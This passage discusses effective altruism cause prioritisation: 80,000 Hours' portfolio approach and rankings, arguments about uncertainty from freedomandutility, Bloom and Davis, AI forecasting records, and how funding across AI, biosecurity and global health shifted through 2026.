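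Independent thinking could have a similar effect. People who work out their own rankings will disagree, so they will spread across causes even if each picks a favourite. This makes it a more promising remedy than asking 80,000 Hours to stress uncertainty, which by Bloom's argument could make everyone less confident without changing which jobs they choose.

### The portfolio approach

80,000 Hours already advises large groups to spread out. Its *Doing good together* recommends a "portfolio approach", in which a community lists the best opportunities open to it as a whole, works out the ideal allocation of people among them, and then considers how to move towards that allocation. It contrasts this with "single-player" thinking, where people treat everyone else's actions as fixed and miss chances to trade places or specialise. For example, someone with a medical background might work on pandemics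 even if they think AI is more pressing, because few others in the community are as well placed to do so.

One of its reasons for spreading out is diminishing returns. The first $10 million for AI alignment research probably achieves more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. Working in more areas also provides information, builds expertise that the community may need later, improves its reputation through visible successes, and allows compromise with people who have other priorities.

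80,000 Hours gives a rough ideal split for a community whose members agree completely on the top priorities:

- 40% in the most effective area
- 23% in the next one or two areas
- 12% in research on global priorities
- 15% across neglected areas that might become top priorities
- 10% in areas with a high probability of success

Any of these figures could easily move by ten points or more, and disagreement about priorities would widen the spread. Even so, 40% in one area is more than twice AI's share of the most engaged EAs in 2019, when AI was the largest area. By this standard, the movement wasn't too concentrated in its largest area. But 80,000 Hours also thought almost everyone worked in a few leading areas or in well-explored popular ones, and it wanted a long tail of people in niche, poorly understood areas. That is close to what freedomandutility asked for in the comments.

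### Research on priorities instead

Charlotte's alternative, more research on which causes matter most, also belongs in the portfolio. 80,000 Hours would put 5–30% of the community's resources into gaining information, which for 3,000 dedicated members means 150 to 900 people, and it guessed that the real number was lower. Gaining information here includes trying new approaches as well as research, so some of the people freedomandutility wants in unpopular causes would help resolve the uncertainty by working there.

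According to *Doing Prioritization Better*, most prioritisation work in the movement as of 2025 compared projects within a cause rather than different causes. That year, the funder Coefficient Giving wound down its cause prioritisation team for global catastrophic risks.

David Bernard, who led the team for its last year, said it had never really achieved "product-market fit". The funder's grantmaking teams had wide remits, and knew their fields and the people in them better than his team did. A separate team worked better in global health and wellbeing, where researchers could study new literatures and build quantitative models. Bernard's team ended up supporting assorted projects and trying to improve how the funder evaluated grants. The leadership decided the team wasn't on track to answer their most important strategic questions and that its staff could do more good elsewhere. They were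 considering other approaches but hadn't settled on one.

The closure is only weak evidence against Charlotte's suggestion, since Bernard says the team wasn't doing cause prioritisation as most people would understand it. But it suggests that hiring people to resolve the uncertainty is harder than it sounds, at least for catastrophic risks, where there are fewer studies to build a model from.

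## Whether AI risk is an exception

freedomandutility's essay mentions AI only twice, once in a caveat about the London conference and once in the claim that errors of a couple of points could put factory farming level with AI. Neither remark is an argument that AI risk is overrated. Errors of the same size in the other direction would put AI further ahead, and the essay gives no reason to think either direction is more likely.

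Thomas Kwa expected many of the hundred alternative movements to miss AI risk, and he was more worried about underrating it than overrating it. He added that the actual EA movement had begun to take it seriously only in the previous few years. If he is right, accidents of history can lead a movement to overlook an important cause as easily as to overrate a minor one.

### The exchange with Joseph Bloom

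Joseph Bloom, who was trying to choose a cause to work on, eventually concluded that he disagreed with the essay about how wide the ranges were. He thought uncertainty could reorder problems within a tier of the list but couldn't move them between tiers. He argued that existential risks are so large that their plausible ranges don't overlap with those of other problems, even for someone who cares only about the near term. He tentatively said the same of the second tier, suggesting that the ranges for nuclear war and extreme climate change might also lie entirely above those for factory farming and global health.

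freedomandutility granted that existential risks stand apart if one accepts the astronomical-waste argument, which counts every future life that extinction would prevent as a loss. If the future could hold 100 trillion people, for instance, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 100 million lives on average. An error of a couple of points hardly matters against numbers like these.

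But freedomandutility thought the ranges for different existential risks probably overlap, so it would be a mistake for every EA to work on AI, or on AI and engineered pandemics, with nobody working on nuclear war, supervolcanoes or climate change. They also argued that people who reject longtermism may still care about existential risks, but would rank them very differently against near-term problems.

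Bloom accepted that existential risks were more likely to overlap with each other. He admitted he hadn't really looked into supervolcanoes or asteroids, because nothing he knew suggested they were worth working on ahead of AI or biosecurity. Skipping causes for this reason is a sensible way to save time, but it also keeps neglected causes neglected.

Bloom was less willing to give up the near-term case, and asked which existential risks would no longer be priorities without longtermism. He cited the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists rarely disagree in practice. Bloom found this convincing because he thought advanced AI was likely this century. He added that pandemics, supervolcanoes and asteroids could cause disasters well short of extinction, which short-termists would also want to prevent.

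Rough arithmetic suggests that the ranges do overlap on scale if only people alive today count. According to 80,000 Hours, about 10 million people in poorer countries die each year of illnesses that are very cheap to prevent or manage. A 10% chance this century of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people amounts to an expected 800 million deaths, or 8 million a year, slightly fewer than those illnesses cause. A 1% chance gives 0.8 million a year, and a 10% chance in the next decade alone gives 80 million a year. These guesses span a factor of 100, and global health falls inside the range. For AI to stay clearly ahead on this view, the risk has to be both high and soon, or most of the lead has to come from how few people work on it.

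In his last comment, Bloom suggested that professing high uncertainty is a socially easier way to show humility. He thought plenty of people were not very uncertain about AI risk, even if they said they were. In its AI profile at the time, 80,000 Hours used phrases like "we're very uncertain", but also called AI a bigger threat to humanity's long-term flourishing than any other issue it knew of. Both statements could be sincere, since someone can be unsure how large a risk is but fairly sure it is the largest. But if Bloom is right about the social incentive, asking EAs to stress uncertainty might change only their language.

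### Weak philosophical evidence

Davis (2025), the chief executive of Rethink Priorities, made a stronger case for uncertainty in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*. Davis traced the uncertainty to weaknesses in philosophy, while freedomandutility had mostly blamed missing data. To choose between malaria nets and pandemic prevention, people need a view on how much future people count, how to treat small probabilities, and what to do when ethical theories disagree. Philosophers mostly approach such questions by comparing intuitions about test cases. Davis cites Nick Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which tested several views about creating new people against a dozen cases and found that every view had trouble with some of them. Beckstead preferred the view that did best, but Davis doubts that evidence of this kind could make anyone 90% sure.

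He also asks readers to imagine that specialists have ten rival accounts of how life began and have disagreed for decades about both the answer and the right methods. He thinks an outsider should give the leading account a probability of around 10%, and a specialist not much more than 20%, even if many specialists say 75% or more. He believes much of cause prioritisation is in this state.

Davis's most distinctive argument concerns how to combine ethical theories when someone is unsure which is right. The method can change where a donor's money goes even if their beliefs stay the same. In an invented example, a donor gives 60% credence to a theory on which health work is worth 1 unit and preventing catastrophes 0, and 40% to a theory on which health work is worth 1 and preventing catastrophes 100. If the donor averages the values, weighted by credence, health work gets 1 and preventing catastrophes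 gets 40, so all the money goes to preventing catastrophes. If the donor uses a majority vote weighted by credence, the first theory wins and all the money goes to health work. If the donor splits the money between the theories in proportion to credence, 40% goes to preventing catastrophes.

Davis found the same effect in Rethink Priorities' "moral parliament", a tool that divides money among projects according to the user's credence in each moral theory. He entered three projects each from global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. With the same ethical and empirical inputs, each cause received at least 75% of the money under at least one allocation method, and in some cases nearly all of it. When he used only consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their outcomes, adding one pest control project substantially changed the result of a ranking-based voting method.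 Small amounts of risk aversion could also change the results greatly, and tended to favour global health and animal welfare.

He considers several ways out:

- *Effective altruism is about consequentialism anyway.* Davis replies that the methods still disagree when every theory in the parliament is consequentialist.
- *Common sense is enough.* It is common sense that extinction would be terrible, but that doesn't tell a donor how much to spend on preventing it instead of on reducing poverty now.
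- *If the evidence is this weak, anything goes.* Davis thinks donors can still reject a charity that does the same job as another less efficiently. The difficulty lies in comparing good charities across causes.
- *Averaging the values is simply the right method.* Then a theory with inflated stakes can take over. Someone might give 10% credence to an ordinary theory and 0.1% to a copy of it that multiplies all the stakes by 100,000. The copy ends up with a thousand times the influence of the original.

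This goes further than freedomandutility's essay, because better forecasts wouldn't remove the problem. But Davis gave every theory equal credence for the main results, which is a debatable choice, and disagreement among the methods doesn't show that they are equally good. He counts the uncertainty as a reason to diversify but leaves the full argument for that to another occasion. He also concedes in a footnote that sufficiently strong empirical views could still favour one cause. People who put AI first hold such views, though Davis thinks people generally shouldn't.

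### The case for putting AI first

80,000 Hours now gives four main reasons for making AI its top choice. Advanced AI might be the most consequential development in history, and human extinction is among the possible outcomes. It could arrive within a decade, so people can't wait for certainty before acting. Fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks, and 80,000 Hours estimates that around 1,000 work on making AI systems do what people intend (alignment) and keeping them in check (control). AI could also change every other problem on the list, so even someone focused on factory farming should consider how AI will affect it.

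The organisation also explains which premises its position depends on. The most controversial are that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, will be transformative and may come soon; that catastrophic risks deserve special attention because of their scale; that all future generations matter; and that work with very uncertain results can still be worth doing.

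| What a reader believes | What 80,000 Hours thinks would follow |
|---|---|
| Rejects all four premises | AI stands out less; factory farming and global health rise |
| Also gives non-humans no moral weight | Global health might come first |
| Ignores future generations and non-humans, but expects transformative AGI as soon as 2030 | AI and biological risks plausibly stay on top |

The last row is close to Bloom's position. AI can keep its place without longtermism, but only with a confident forecast about the technology.

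Forecasts like that have done well recently. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he scored himself too. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

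Todd had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher thought it would take until about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

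Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, while the actual score was 40.7%. The survey's clear errors were underestimates. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

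The record supports freedomandutility's premise that probabilities based on belief can be badly wrong, even when they come from experts. But anyone who discounted AI for that reason would have corrected in the wrong direction, at least on the speed of progress. This is relevant to Kwa's earlier objection that a critic must identify the direction of the bias.

However, the speed of AI progress is only one input to the ranking of causes. None of the forecasts described here was about the probability of a catastrophe, and people may or may not be able to control a model that proves theorems. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment so far, so capabilities have grown much faster than at least some of their consequences. Faster progress makes the danger more urgent but leaves less time to reduce it, which could lower solvability. Benchmark results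 also have no bearing on how much weight people in the far future deserve, so they don't affect Davis's argument.

### How the ranking changed

In its 2024 revision, 80,000 Hours put factory farming roughly level with nuclear weapons, and climate change roughly level with global health. This moved problems across the boundary where Bloom had suspected no overlap. AI stayed above factory farming because 80,000 Hours thought the chance of an AI catastrophe this century was plausibly in the single or even double digits of percent. So freedomandutility was right that factory farming could catch up with some existential risks, but by 80,000 Hours' judgement it hasn't caught up with AI.

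Climate change moved mostly because the facts had changed. Funding had risen, and the warming that current policies implied for 2100 had fallen from about 3.9°C in a 2014 projection to about 2.7°C. Factory farming moved up a tier even though 80,000 Hours now counted $410 million a year going to it, over four times the older estimate, which on its own would lower its neglectedness score by more than a point. The case for raising it relied on the huge number of animals, research by Rethink Priorities on their capacity to suffer, and doubts about whether anyone can predictably improve the far future or whether that future will be good. Those doubts are much like the ones in Davis's article.

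The same revision created a category of "emerging challenges", such as the moral status of digital minds and the governance of space. 80,000 Hours was very uncertain about these but thought they could rival its top problems. It noted that AI safety had been in the same position about a decade earlier, and that the field's pioneers had an outsized impact partly because nobody else was working on it. This example is a good argument for sending some people into obscure causes.

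80,000 Hours merged its categories into a single ranking in 2025. The "meta" problems it removed included institutional decision-making, which freedomandutility wanted more people to work on, though 80,000 Hours still considers it very important. By March 2026 the top two problems on the list were losing control of powerful AI systems and people using AI to seize power. Pandemics came next, followed by a group of five problems, four of them about AI. The list has become more varied, but mostly in the AI problems it includes.

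In 2025, William MacAskill similarly proposed that the whole movement take on a wider range of AI-related causes, beyond the familiar work on safety. His proposal answers part of the essay's complaint, since research on digital minds needs different skills from research on controlling AI systems. But it does little for someone who doubts that AI will be transformative, because if AI isn't, all of these causes matter less.

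### Where the money went

Some funders have concentrated on AI more heavily than freedomandutility would probably like. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a small group of donors, chiefly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* puts its 2025 total at $34.33 million. A forum post, *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, estimates that about $29 million, or 86%, went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, based on a classification of the 89 recipients from their websites. One year's figures can't show a trend, and the fund was never meant to represent the whole movement. Its 2026 round added separate competitions for climate change and animal welfare, worth $2–4 million each according to Granted AI, a directory of grants.

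The Long-Term Future Fund had a broader remit and had made over 820 grants since 2017. In August 2026 it announced that it was closing, and EA Funds, which runs several of the movement's grantmaking funds, launched a Transformative AI Fund with a new team. The new fund will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI. Nuclear war researchers whose work doesn't involve AI, who are among the people freedomandutility wanted to keep, have lost a possible source of early funding.

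This didn't result from a new ranking of causes, though. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had other valuable work to do and found the legal constraints on unusual grants frustrating. The old fund had already become mostly an AI fund in practice. EA Funds says it narrowed the remit because it currently sees fewer opportunities in biosecurity and nuclear risk and has limited expertise in them.

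Funding for global health has also grown. Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, which it called a one-off surge. The increase is 24 times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's entire 2025 round, so the shift towards AI is clearer in the movement's attention and its specialist funds than in its total spending.

Work on AI may soon have much more money as well. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that new AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what donors intend to give, with much of the early spending going to work on AI. EA Funds doubts that there are enough organisations to use the money. If enough appear, AI will become less neglected and, by 80,000 Hours' own reasoning, less pressing.
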